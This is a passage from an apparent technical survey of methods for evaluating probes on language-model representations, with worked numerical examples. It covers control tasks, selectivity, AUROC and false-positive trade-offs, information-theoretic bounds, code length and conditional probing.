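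The control also has to change with the test. When Mehrafarin and Konstas tried each probe on the other tasks, they dropped the random labels, because the label drawn for a position in one task is unrelated to the one drawn in another. They kept the shuffled labels, since early positions might have an advantage in several tasks. The shuffled control hardly transferred, with an average AUROC of 0.518 for LLaMA and 0.507 for Qwen.

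### Whole series of labels

In some tasks, every position has a label, and the labels within a sequence depend on one another. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small networks on three such tasks. In the parity task, the label at each position is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In the bracket task, it is the number of brackets still open, up to ten. In the third task, it is the combined effect of a series of reorderings of three objects, which has six possible values.

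Jiang's control shuffles whole series of labels between sequences. Each series is still realistic, with the nesting depth rising or falling by one at each bracket, but it is now paired with a different input. The following table compares the control with uniform guessing and with the accuracy achievable from position alone.

| Task | Uniform guessing | Position alone | Range of control means |
|---|---|---|---|
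| Parity | 0.500 | 0.5000 | 0.4980–0.5020 |
| Bracket depth | 0.091 | 0.2423 | 0.2415–0.2432 |
| Reorderings | 0.167 | 0.1771 | 0.1747–0.1788 |

Control accuracy matches the position baseline in every case and shows no pattern across layers. This is almost inevitable, because the test sequences are new and their control labels come from unrelated sequences, so only the typical labels at each position can help. The result therefore doesn't show that these probes have little capacity to memorise, but it does give the right baseline. For bracket depth, subtracting the 9% accuracy of uniform guessing instead would credit every probe with 15 points that it could get from position alone. The correction doesn't change the conclusion here because the real scores are so high (between 0.9997 and 1 for parity, and 1 for bracket depth), but it could for a weaker probe.

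The shuffle doesn't rule out another shortcut. Nesting depth equals the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so a probe can compute it from running counts even if the network keeps no record of which bracket opened when. Shuffling the labels across sequences also breaks their link to these counts, so the control stays at the position baseline whether or not the real probe uses the counts.

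For a question about that record, Jiang controlled for the counts directly. The target was the type of the innermost open bracket, such as round or square, at positions where a closing bracket had just exposed a bracket opened at least eight tokens earlier. Jiang first measured how accurately simple features predict this type. The current token alone gives 49.6% and position alone 49.9%, but the counts give 75.5%. Jiang then built a test set with matched counts and matched last four tokens, on which the counts and the last four tokens each give exactly 50%.

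On this set, a linear probe on the third of four layers reached 96.1% in transformers trained to predict the bracket type, but only 54.3% in transformers trained to predict the depth. This result is stronger evidence than a difference between two scores, because neither the counts nor the last four tokens can explain any of it. But the method requires a researcher to name the shortcut in advance and to have enough data for the matching, which is easy with generated brackets and much harder with ordinary text.

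### When every test input is new

A control that cannot be memorised can still be useful if the chance level is hard to guess. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studies function vectors. A function vector is the difference between a model's average activations on prompts with worked examples of a task and its average activations on prompts without examples. Adding this vector to the activations can make the model perform the task. Nadaf trained MLP probes on six models for 12 tasks to test whether the correct answer could also be decoded from the intermediate layers. A probe was scored as correct if the right answer was among its ten highest-ranked answers.

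As a control, Nadaf shuffled the answers among the inputs, so that "banana" might get the answer "blue", and held out a fifth of the inputs for testing. Nadaf describes this control as capturing both memorisation and the use of answer frequencies, but only the frequencies can help the probe on inputs it didn't see in training.

The control probes overturned the result for one task, naming the colour of an object. The real probes scored between 82% and 88% on the six models, but the control probes scored between 88% and 99%. Most objects in the data have one of a few colours, so a probe that ignores the object and lists the ten most common colours is nearly always right. Nadaf therefore rejected all six apparent successes. By contrast, when the answer was the first letter of a word, the probe on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B scored 91.2% and its control scored 34.6%, close to the 38% that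 guessing any ten letters would give if all 26 were equally common.

A simpler baseline, the ten most common answers in the training data, would have revealed the same problem with colours. The test sets are also small. The colour task has 85 objects, and the test fifth contains 17, so each test object accounts for about six percentage points. Nadaf required a selectivity of at least five points, which is less than one object. That threshold is enough to reject the colour results, but it is a weak reason to accept a borderline one. The weakest success that Nadaf accepts, on capital cities in the instruction-tuned Mistral, has a real score of 11.8% and a selectivity of 11 points, or about two of the 18 test countries.

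Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, used no control task. Their linear probes predict how often a given letter occurs in a word, such as the two p's in "apple", from the representations of LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models. Each word appears in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so they argue that a probe gains nothing by memorising letter counts for the training words and that a control task is unnecessary. They add that a token's identity does not reveal its spelling, and that a linear probe has little capacity to memorise.

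Datta and colleagues are right about whole words. A control with one random label per word would score at chance on their test set, so subtracting its score would add nothing. But when a model splits a word into several tokens, the probe usually reads the representation of the last one, and endings such as "-ing" can recur in many words. A probe that recognises this ending can predict at least one "i". Datta and colleagues reply that the full combination of tokens never recurs, which rules out recalling the complete answer but not making a good guess from part of it. A probe could use endings to learn a control that gives each final token its own random label.

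This problem does not arise in one of their settings, because the probe counts letters within single tokens and no token occurs in two sets. The probe could still use length as a cue, since longer tokens contain more of most letters. A baseline that predicts the count from length alone would show how much this matters, but a control that assigns each token a random label would not.

### Should memorisation count against a probe?

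Pimentel and colleagues object to the aim of selectivity, not just to particular designs. They regard probing as an estimate of how much information the representations contain about a property. With H(T) for the uncertainty about the property, H(T | R) for the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known, and H_q for the probe's cross-entropy,

H_q = H(T | R) + KL

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so H(T) − H_q never exceeds the true information and approaches it as the probe improves. Researchers should therefore use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether high accuracy means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a "false dichotomy",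 since learning the task from the representation is the same as finding the information in it.

They also ask why memorisation should count against a probe. Knowing a language includes knowing its words, which people have to learn one by one. A measure that penalises memorised facts about words seems to exclude part of what linguists mean by competence.

One reply is that it matters whether the probe or the network does the learning. In a control task, the probe learns the label of "dog" from the researcher's training data. The network only has to distinguish "dog" from other words, which a network with random weights can also do. If the network itself has learned which words are nouns, a probe should be able to recognise nouns that were absent from its own training data. Researchers can therefore penalise memorisation by the probe while accepting that the network may have memorised which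 words are nouns.

Another reply follows from the proof by Pimentel and colleagues that representations contain as much information about a property as the sentence does. If the aim is to estimate this information, their advice to use the best probe is sound, and memorisation is no fault. But because the sentence determines the amount, it doesn't show what a particular network has learned. Pimentel and colleagues use this consequence to question whether probing makes sense at all. Researchers who still want to compare networks or layers have to ask how easily a probe can extract the property, so the probe's capacity matters again.

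The objection does apply to properties that belong to the word itself, such as the lexemes in Li and Subramani's study. Even a network that encodes lexemes very well would score poorly on selectivity, because the real task resembles the control too closely. Selectivity is better suited to properties that depend on context or that many words share.

### Control accuracy on a random network

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a conflict between selectivity and the usual random-weights baseline. They compared linear and MLP probes on 12-layer GPT-2 with a third method, which trains a prefix of 200 artificial token vectors rather than a classifier. Given the prefix, a sentence and a word from it, the frozen model outputs the word's part of speech. They repeated everything on a version of GPT-2 with random parameters. The control task gave each distinct word a random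 tag.

| Network | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Trained | MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Trained | Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Random | Prompt | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Random | MLP | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Random | Linear | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

On the trained network, the prompt has the lowest selectivity of the three probes and so looks like the worst. On the random network, however, its accuracy is barely above the 12.58% it would get by always giving the most common tag, while the MLP reaches almost 48%. On three other tasks (named entities, semantic roles and coreference), the prompt's accuracy on the random network was exactly what it would get by always giving the most common label. Li and colleagues therefore consider the prompt the best probe, since it seems to learn little by itself.

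They explain the conflict by questioning the assumption that random labels ensure only the probe can have learned the control task. If that were true, control accuracy should not depend much on the network. But replacing the network's trained parameters with random ones lowers control accuracy by 67 percentage points for the prompt, 24 for the MLP and 13 for the linear probe. Control accuracy must therefore reflect the representation as well as the probe.

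This refutes a common reading of control accuracy but not the definition of selectivity, which applies to a probe family on a given representation. In the ELMo experiments, control accuracy also depended on the representation, but the linear probe's control accuracy was highest on the untrained encoder. The results probably differ because the untrained encoder received ELMo's trained word vectors, from which a probe can easily identify words, whereas Li and colleagues reset all of the model's parameters. Studies that report a random-weights baseline should therefore specify which parameters they randomised.

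The reversed ranking is harder to resolve because the two tests measure different things. The prompt scores poorly on the random network, which shows that it cannot learn the task without a trained one. With a trained network, it reaches 74.48% on random tags, so it can memorise arbitrary tags for a large share of the words. Neither test measures how much memorisation contributes to its 94.28% on the real tags, so the claim that the prompt mostly extracts existing knowledge remains open. Li and colleagues suggest that the prefix works by modifying the model's internal representations as they form. If so, the trained network helps with the memorising, and both tests rely on a division between network and probe that is no longer clear.

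The same results show how label frequencies can produce selectivity by themselves. On the random network, the prompt has a selectivity of 5.48, higher than that of the other two probes. But the most common real tag covers 12.58% of the words, and the most common random tag only 6.58%, so a probe that always gave the most common tag would have a selectivity of 6.00. Drawing the control labels from the real distribution, as Hewitt and Liang did, reduces such differences.

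### Two traps in the arithmetic

Selectivity is the difference between scores on two tasks that may not be equally hard, which is why it was negative for two properties in the Pythia experiments. Suppose a probe predicts the right distance between a word and its head for 45% of words, and the right random label for 70%. Its selectivity is −25 points. If always guessing the most common distance would be right for only 30% of words, the probe still beats that baseline by 15 points. A researcher who took the negative selectivity to mean that the representations lack the property would miss this gain.

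The second trap concerns R², where a useless probe can score far below zero. In the Pythia tasks that use R², training and test inputs do not overlap, so the control labels for the test data are unrelated to anything the probe has learned. If the labels have variance σ², and the probe's predictions vary around the same mean with variance v, the expected squared error is σ² + v. It follows that

R² = 1 − (σ² + v)/σ² = −v/σ²

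A probe that always predicted the mean would have v = 0 and an R² of zero. Fitting random training labels makes a probe's predictions vary on new inputs too, and because those predictions are unrelated to the inputs' labels, its R² falls below zero.

Two probes can have the same R² of 0.80 on the real task but different selectivity. Suppose one has fitted the random labels closely, so that its control predictions have a quarter of the variance of the labels. Its control R² is −0.25 and its selectivity is 1.05. The other is more strongly regularised and its control predictions stay near the mean, which gives it a control R² of −0.02 and a selectivity of 0.82. The probe more prone to memorising gets the higher selectivity, although selectivity is meant to penalise memorising. When training and test inputs don't overlap, the real R² needs no correction for memorised labels, so researchers can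 report it without subtracting the control score. If they want to keep the subtraction for consistency with other tasks, they can treat negative control scores as zero.

Whether subtracting the control score matters also depends on the research question. Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to know when during training each property becomes easier to decode, so they looked for the steepest rise in selectivity. Subtracting a nearly constant control score, as in many of their tasks, shifts the curve vertically without moving its steepest point. They compared this point with the first peak of a second measure, based on the gradients of the model's training loss, to see which came first. Replacing selectivity with the raw score changed the outcome for one of 12 tasks in each of the two models. They still advise caution in interpreting the timing when selectivity is negative overall.

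## Choosing the measure: accuracy, ranking, cross-entropy and code length

If a score measures the wrong thing, subtracting a control score does not fix it. The same probe on the same data can look good by one measure and useless by another, and measures can disagree about which of two layers is better.

### Rare classes and false alarms

Suppose a probe has to flag harmful requests, and 100 of the 10,000 test inputs are harmful. At the researcher's threshold, the probe catches 90% of the harmful requests but also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless ones.

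| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 |

The probe classifies 9,495 inputs correctly, an accuracy of 94.95%. A rule that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 99% but detects no harmful inputs. The rule scores higher because nearly all the inputs are harmless. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, is 92.5% for the probe and 50% for the rule.

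Only 90 of the 585 flagged requests are harmful, a precision of 15%, and neither kind of accuracy shows this. If half of the inputs were harmful, the same probe would have a precision of about 95%. A researcher who tests a detector on balanced data can therefore badly overestimate its precision when harmful requests are rare.

AUROC does not depend on how rare the positive class is, because it compares one random positive example with one random negative one. But it covers every threshold, including those that would produce far too many false alarms. Suppose probe A ranks 60 of 100 harmful requests above every harmless one and scatters the other 40 at random among the harmless ones. Probe B spreads all 100 evenly among the highest-scoring fifth of the harmless requests.

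| | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Recall at a 20% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 0.80 | 60% | 68% |
| Probe B | 0.90 | 5% | 100% |

Recall is the share of positive examples that the probe detects. If people must review every alarm and can tolerate only 99 false ones, probe A detects 60 harmful requests, while probe B, despite its higher AUROC, detects five. Probe B is better as a low-compute first filter.

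Measuring recall at a low false-positive rate requires many negative examples. With 100, a rate of 1% allows only one false positive, so one unusual example can determine the result. When a study covers several datasets, its AUROC depends on whether the researcher pools the examples or averages the AUROCs of the individual datasets.

### Accurate answers with poor probabilities

Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, report a case in which accuracy and cross-entropy lead to different conclusions. They trained five variants of a model that answers questions about pictures, then used linear probes to predict the correct answer (A, B, C or D) from the model's state when it produces its answer. As a control, they gave each of the 191 questions a random letter. Selectivity was above 25 percentage points for all five variants.

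Zhang and colleagues also computed a lower bound on how much information the state contains about the answer. They subtracted the probe's cross-entropy from the uncertainty about the answer, which is 1.267 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and set the bound to zero where the difference was negative. The last column, explained below, is recalculated from their accuracies.

| Model variant | Probe accuracy | Cross-entropy | Bound on information | Bound with fixed confidence |
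|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.1% | 1.151 | 0.116 | 0.31 |
| Noise added in training | 66.0% | 1.307 | 0 | 0.25 |
| One training objective dropped midway | 64.9% | 1.122 | 0.145 | 0.23 |
| Two-stage training | 50.2% | 1.954 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Three-stage training | 48.7% | 1.935 | 0 | 0.01 |

The selectivities are inflated. A control with one random label per question scores near 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four letters, but always answering "A" would score 37.2% (71 of 191 questions). The weakest probe is only 11.5 points more accurate than always answering "A".

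The bounds, however, look worse than they should. Giving each letter a probability of one quarter would yield a cross-entropy of 1.386 nats per question. The last two probes have a higher cross-entropy than this, so they must make some mistakes with high confidence. They are probably overfitting, because each probe has 2,048 input features and only about 153 training questions.

The last column keeps each probe's answers but replaces its probabilities. The chosen letter always gets a probability a equal to the probe's overall accuracy, and the other three share the rest equally. The cross-entropy is then

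H = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/3)

With this change, the second probe's bound rises from zero to 0.25 nats. (A real study would estimate *a* on separate data.) The original bound was therefore zero because the probe's probabilities were poor, and it does not show that the state lacks the answer. For the last two variants, even the corrected bounds are close to zero, which cannot be seen from their selectivity of more than 25 points.

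### Errors on numerical properties

Accuracy does not apply to properties such as a city's latitude. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, compare the probe's error with the control's by division:

probe error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task)

One study trained probes to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities from language models' representations of the cities' names. For the control, it shuffled the coordinates among the cities and averaged the errors over ten shuffles. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than the control scores 0. If the real probe misses by 3,000 km on average and the control by 6,000 km, the score is 0.5.

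With MLP probes, the values for cities ranged from 0.42 for GPT-2 to 0.67 for Word2Vec, an older system that gives each word a fixed vector. Despite these respectable values, the average errors in the coordinate experiments were roughly 2,500 to 5,000 km. The probes could often place a city on the right continent but not in the right country, so a study should also report the error in kilometres.

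Division reduces the distortion that subtraction caused in the R² example above. The two probes in that example have selectivities of 1.05 and 0.82, but their error reductions are 0.84 and 0.80.

A probe can still score well because its control performed poorly. When a linear probe predicted the populations of countries, GPT-2 had the highest error reduction of all the models, 0.37, although its error on the real task was the largest, because its control error was even larger. The score also depends on how error is measured. Halving every error gives an error reduction of 0.5 for distances but 0.75 for squared errors. Liétard and colleagues used distances for coordinates and squared errors for populations, so their values for the two tasks are not comparable.

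### Code length

None of these measures records how much training data a probe needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, capture this by treating probing as a problem of communication. Alice has the representations and the labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If Bob already had the trained probe, the labels would cost

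−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

bits, where xᵢ is a representation and yᵢ its label. This is the cross-entropy summed over all examples. Since Bob doesn't have the probe, the message must also convey, directly or indirectly, what the probe has learned.

The online code does this indirectly:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, its random starting weights, the training method and the points t₁, t₂, …, t_S that divide the n labels into blocks.
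2. Alice sends the first block without a probe, at log₂ K bits per label for K classes.
3. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses it to encode the next block.
4. They repeat the third step with more and more labels until Bob has them all.

With θᵢ for the probe's weights after training on the first tᵢ labels, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their representations)

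where i runs from 1 to S − 1. Each label costs what the probe loses on it before training on it.

Take 800 labels in four classes, with blocks ending at 100, 200, 400 and 800. The table compares two representations.

| Block | Labels in block | Labels used for training | Representation A: bits per label | A: cost | Representation B: bits per label | B: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
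| 2 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.9 | 190 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 0.6 | 120 | 1.6 | 320 |
| 4 | 400 | 400 | 0.3 | 120 | 0.9 | 360 |
| Total | 800 | | | 540 | | 1,070 |

Sending the labels at two bits each would take 1,600 bits, so A compresses them by a factor of about 3.0 and B by 1.5. If the probe on B caught up in the last block, with a loss of 0.3 bits per label, its total would still be 830 bits. A cross-entropy measured only at the end would not show that this probe learned more slowly.

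The variational code instead pays for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_θ∼β [Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here α and β are probability distributions over the probe's weights. Alice and Bob agree on α in advance, and training adjusts β. The first term is the code length of the probe, and the second is that of the labels. Weights that can be imprecise without harming the predictions take few bits to send. The training method that Voita and Titov used also removes hidden units that take more bits to send than they save on the labels.

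They tested both codes on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data and control task, using an MLP probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 contains context-free word vectors. Code lengths are in thousands of bits, and each cell gives the real task first and the control task second.

| Layer | Accuracy | Online code | Variational code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
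| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real ones, yet the random labels need a much longer code. The two results are compatible because accuracy and code length measure different things, though Voita and Titov conclude that code length is correct and accuracy is not. A layer 0 vector is context-free, so it cannot show whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, but it fully determines the word's random label. Accuracy on random labels can therefore be higher once the probe has seen enough words. Real tags need a shorter code because similar words tend to share them, whereas the probe has to learn each word's random label separately.

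Probe size confirms this difference in effort. After pruning, the variational probe for layer 0 kept 33 and 49 units in its two hidden layers for the real tags, but 214 and 137 for the random ones. Hewitt and Liang had searched by hand for small probes and small training sets that separated the two tasks. Code length accounts for both probe size and training set size without a search.

Code length was also more stable than accuracy. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of ten probe settings, while code length was shorter for the real labels in all ten. Across five runs with different random seeds, the accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 sometimes changed. Layer 1 led 97.48% to 97.31% with one seed, and layer 2 led 97.48% to 97.38% with another. The code lengths of the two layers remained clearly different across the five runs.

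This does not settle which ELMo layer represents parts of speech better. Layer 1 has the shorter code for the real tags, so code length alone favors it. But the gap between the control code and the real code is larger on layer 2 (602,000 bits, against 419,000 on layer 1, using the online code), so subtracting the real code length from the control's favors layer 2, as selectivity does.

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy whose weights above layer 0 were random. On layer 1, the probes' tagging accuracies were close, at 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one, but the online code needed 192,000 bits for the trained network and 294,000 for the random one. Such differences were common across seven tasks, with one exception that they do not discuss. For coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing), the variational code on layer 2 was longer for the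 trained network (56,800 bits) than for the random one (54,300), although the online code was shorter for the trained network, as expected. The two codes also ranked the trained layers differently for named entities and for relations between words, so although they generally agree, they may give different answers in a close comparison.

A code length is hard to interpret by itself because it grows with the number of labels and depends on the choice of blocks, the training method or, for the variational code, the distribution α. Code lengths are most useful for comparing representations on the same labels with the same procedure.

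### Information and control functions

As explained above, Pimentel and colleagues favour the most accurate probe because a lower cross-entropy H_q gives a tighter bound on the information in the representation:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q

In Pimentel and colleagues' English data, the probe on BERT shows that the representations remove at least 3.38 of the 3.61 bits of uncertainty about a word's tag. A probe with a cross-entropy of 0.50 would give a lower bound of only 3.11 bits. Both figures ignore sampling error in the test data. To get a tight bound, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 MLPs for each estimate and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data.

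They also propose an alternative to the control task, the control function, which changes the representations and leaves the labels alone. For example, the function c can replace BERT's vector for "love" in a sentence with a context-free vector for the word "love". The gain is the information that this replacement loses:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

To estimate it, they trained one probe on BERT's vectors and another on the replacements, then subtracted the BERT probe's cross-entropy from the other probe's. The replacements were either one vector per word, which the probe learned from its own training data, or vectors from fastText, a system trained beforehand on large amounts of text. The following results are in bits.

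| Language and property | BERT | fastText | Gain over fastText | Learned word vectors | Gain over learned vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, part of speech | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Turkish, part of speech | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| English, dependency label | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.35 | 0.89 |
| Turkish, dependency label | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 | 2.01 | 0.89 |

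(Because of rounding, some gains differ by 0.01 from the difference between the cross-entropies.)

BERT had a positive gain over fastText for parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, though for dependency labels it did in all eleven. A true gain cannot be negative, since c(R) is computed from R and can contain no information that R lacks. The estimate can be, because

estimated gain = true gain + error of the control probe − error of the real probe

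where each error is the amount by which a probe's cross-entropy exceeds the best achievable value. The Turkish probe must have made poorer use of BERT's vectors than of fastText's. A single probe gives a lower bound on information, but the difference between two such bounds can be too high or too low.

The gain also depends heavily on the baseline. For Turkish parts of speech, BERT adds half a bit over the learned word vectors and apparently nothing over fastText. The half-bit gain is partly due to how little a probe can learn about rare words from its own training set.

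### Information that a limited probe can use

The bound leaves the earlier problem in place, that a perfect probe would find as much information in any network that keeps its inputs distinct. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. In classical information theory, it reveals the sender's plans as fully as the plain text does, but an opponent without the key cannot use it. The paper therefore defines information relative to a restricted set V of predictors. Applied to probing, V is a probe family, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains once the best member f of the family has seen R is

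H_V(T | R) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(T | R)]

and the usable information is

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

where H_V(T) is the uncertainty for the best member that sees no representation. With V unrestricted, this becomes ordinary mutual information.

In the earlier example, the label depends on whether two features agree. If each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the features contain one bit of information about the label. A small MLP can use the whole bit, but a linear probe can use none of it. If the network's next layer computes whether the features agree, the information usable by a linear probe rises from zero to one bit, although the total information cannot rise. Alain and Bengio's finding that linear probes make fewer errors on deeper layers fits this definition.

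A claim about usable information is relative to a family of probes. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, describe the family as a hypothesis about how the representation encodes the property, and advise researchers to choose it for reasons outside the theory. Usable information is defined by the best probe in the family, however hard that probe is to find, so unlike code length it does not account for how many examples the probe needs.

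Usable information can also be measured for a single example, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls pointwise information. It is the gain in the correct label's log₂ probability when the predictor sees the input. If the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.90, the value is 1.85 bits, and if it falls to 0.05, the value is −2.32 bits. A negative value means that the input misleads the predictor on that example.

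### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score from a representation's score can hide what the representation adds. Suppose 90% of the words in a corpus have only one possible tag. A probe on word identity tags all of these correctly and half of the other 10%, for an accuracy of 95%. A probe on a representation that encodes only the tags of the ambiguous words might reach just 28%, if it guesses correctly for a fifth of the unambiguous words. The representation supplies the information that word identity lacks, but the difference of −67 points makes it look useless.

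Hewitt and colleagues instead give the probe both inputs at once. With B for the baseline, R for the representation and [B; R] for the two vectors joined,

conditional performance = Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

The zeros in the second term fill the place of the missing representation. In the example, the joint probe can reach 100%, so the conditional performance is 5 points. If Perf is the negative cross-entropy, the difference estimates the conditional usable information

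I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

Pimentel and colleagues also describe their gain as conditional information, but they train one probe on R and another on the baseline. The two approaches agree for perfect probes, which can recover the word from its representation. A linear probe may be unable to recover the word, and the measured gain is then lower because the probe on R misses information that the baseline supplies.

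Hewitt and colleagues designed the method partly to answer the question about ELMo's layers. Using linear probes and layer 0 as the baseline, they obtained the following values in bits.

| Property | Separate probes: layer 1 | Separate probes: layer 2 | Joint probe: layer 1 | Joint probe: layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, detailed tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
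| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For detailed tags, layer 1's lead over layer 2 shrinks from 0.04 to 0.01 bits. Much of its apparent advantage came from information that was already in the word vectors, as Hewitt and Liang suspected. But layer 1 still leads, so this result does not support their reversed ranking.

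In the sentiment row, adding the baseline to the probe's input lowers the value for layer 1 from 0.18 to 0.17. The probe can ignore the baseline, so adding it cannot reduce the information available, and the drop must be estimation error. The remaining gap between the layers for detailed tags is also 0.01, so the data do not support a firm ranking there. For dependency labels, a lead of 0.13 bits remains.

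When Hewitt and colleagues used separate probes on the 12-layer model RoBERTa, part-of-speech information seemed to decline in the later layers. With the joint probe, they found that the part-of-speech information missing from the word vectors remained accessible much deeper in the network.

### Accuracy against complexity

Conditional probing still requires a choice of probe family. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, propose to vary the probe's complexity and report the whole trade-off. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes together form a frontier. For linear probes, they minimised

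−Σ log p(tᵢ | hᵢ) + λ‖W‖\*

where ‖W‖\* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the probe's weight matrix. Raising λ produces simpler probes. For MLPs, they measured complexity by shuffling the labels and recording how many of them the probe could learn. This resembles a control task, but they shuffled labels between tokens and measured accuracy on the training data, so a probe needs to memorise single occurrences and not just words.

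The hypervolume summarises a frontier in one number. If complexity runs from 0 to 1 and the optimal probes have complexities c₁ < c₂ < … < c_m and accuracies a₁, …, a_m, it is the area under the steps:

hypervolume = Σ aᵢ (cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ), with c_m₊₁ = 1

Suppose probes of one representation reach accuracies of 60%, 80% and 90% at complexities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Its hypervolume is 0.18 + 0.32 + 0.09 = 0.59. Probes of another reach 75% at 0.1 and 85% at 0.9, for a hypervolume of 0.685. The second representation scores higher even though the first permits the most accurate probe, so Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues advise researchers to show the curves alongside the hypervolume.

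Demanding simplicity alone led to odd results. For part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText vectors and plain word-identity vectors gave higher accuracy than BERT at every level of the nuclear norm. This may be partly because the word-identity vectors were trained together with the probe, while the penalty applied only to W. But the task is also easy to solve from word identity, since a dictionary of the labels seen in training tagged 86% of English words correctly.

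They therefore recommend harder tasks, and tested dependency parsing, in which the probe's output has to yield the whole tree. The hypervolumes, with shuffled labels as the measure of complexity, were:

| Representation | English | Finnish | Turkish | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word identity | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| fastText | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| BERT | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

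BERT now leads clearly in English and Finnish. The exception is Marathi, which has far less data than the other languages, with about 3,000 training words in Pimentel and colleagues' experiments. A frontier, like a single score, depends on how well the probes could be trained.

### Are selectivity and information gain equivalent?

With so many measures, it would be convenient if some of them amounted to the same thing. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that this is true of selectivity and of the gain from a control function. If selectivity uses cross-entropy instead of accuracy, and C is the control label, it can be written as

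H_q(control) − H_q(real) = I(T; R) − I(C; R) + H(C) − H(T) + KL(control) − KL(real)

where each KL term is the probe's error on that task. Zhu and Rudzicz assume that the control labels are independent of the representations, so that I(C; R) drops out, and note that the two KL terms nearly cancel if the probe fits both tasks equally well. What remains is I(T; R) plus a constant. Under a similar assumption, that the control function's output is completely random, the gain also estimates I(T; R).

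The first assumption fails for Hewitt and Liang's control task. The control label depends only on the word, and the representation normally identifies the word, so I(C; R) is not zero but as large as it can be, H(C). Substituting this gives

H_q(control) − H_q(real) = −H(T | R) + KL(control) − KL(real)

For perfect probes, this selectivity is never positive, because a probe that memorises every word predicts the control labels with no loss, while some real tags may remain uncertain. The gain over word identity is never negative. Selectivity is useful only because real probes don't fully learn the control task. Li and colleagues' finding that control accuracy depends on the network's weights also contradicts the assumption of independence.

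The equivalence does hold if every token gets its own random label and the control function returns pure noise. But then the control task no longer measures memorisation of words, and the control function no longer isolates the effect of context.

Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the two criteria on multilingual BERT, using more than 10,000 probe settings. They report the following rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

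| Language | Selectivity (accuracy) and gain (cross-entropy) | Selectivity: accuracy and cross-entropy | Gain: accuracy and cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| French | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

The criteria rank individual probes very differently, though they support some of the same broad advice, such as using a little weight decay. The paper describes them as highly correlated because the first column is about as high as the other two, but all three columns are close to zero. Even within a single criterion, replacing accuracy with cross-entropy changes the ranking almost completely.

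### Matching the measure to the claim

Since the measures are not interchangeable, the claim has to determine the choice.

| Claim | Suitable measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| A detector is good enough to use | Recall at a tolerable false-positive rate | Precision at the expected share of positives |
| The probe generally ranks positives above negatives | AUROC | Number of examples in each class |
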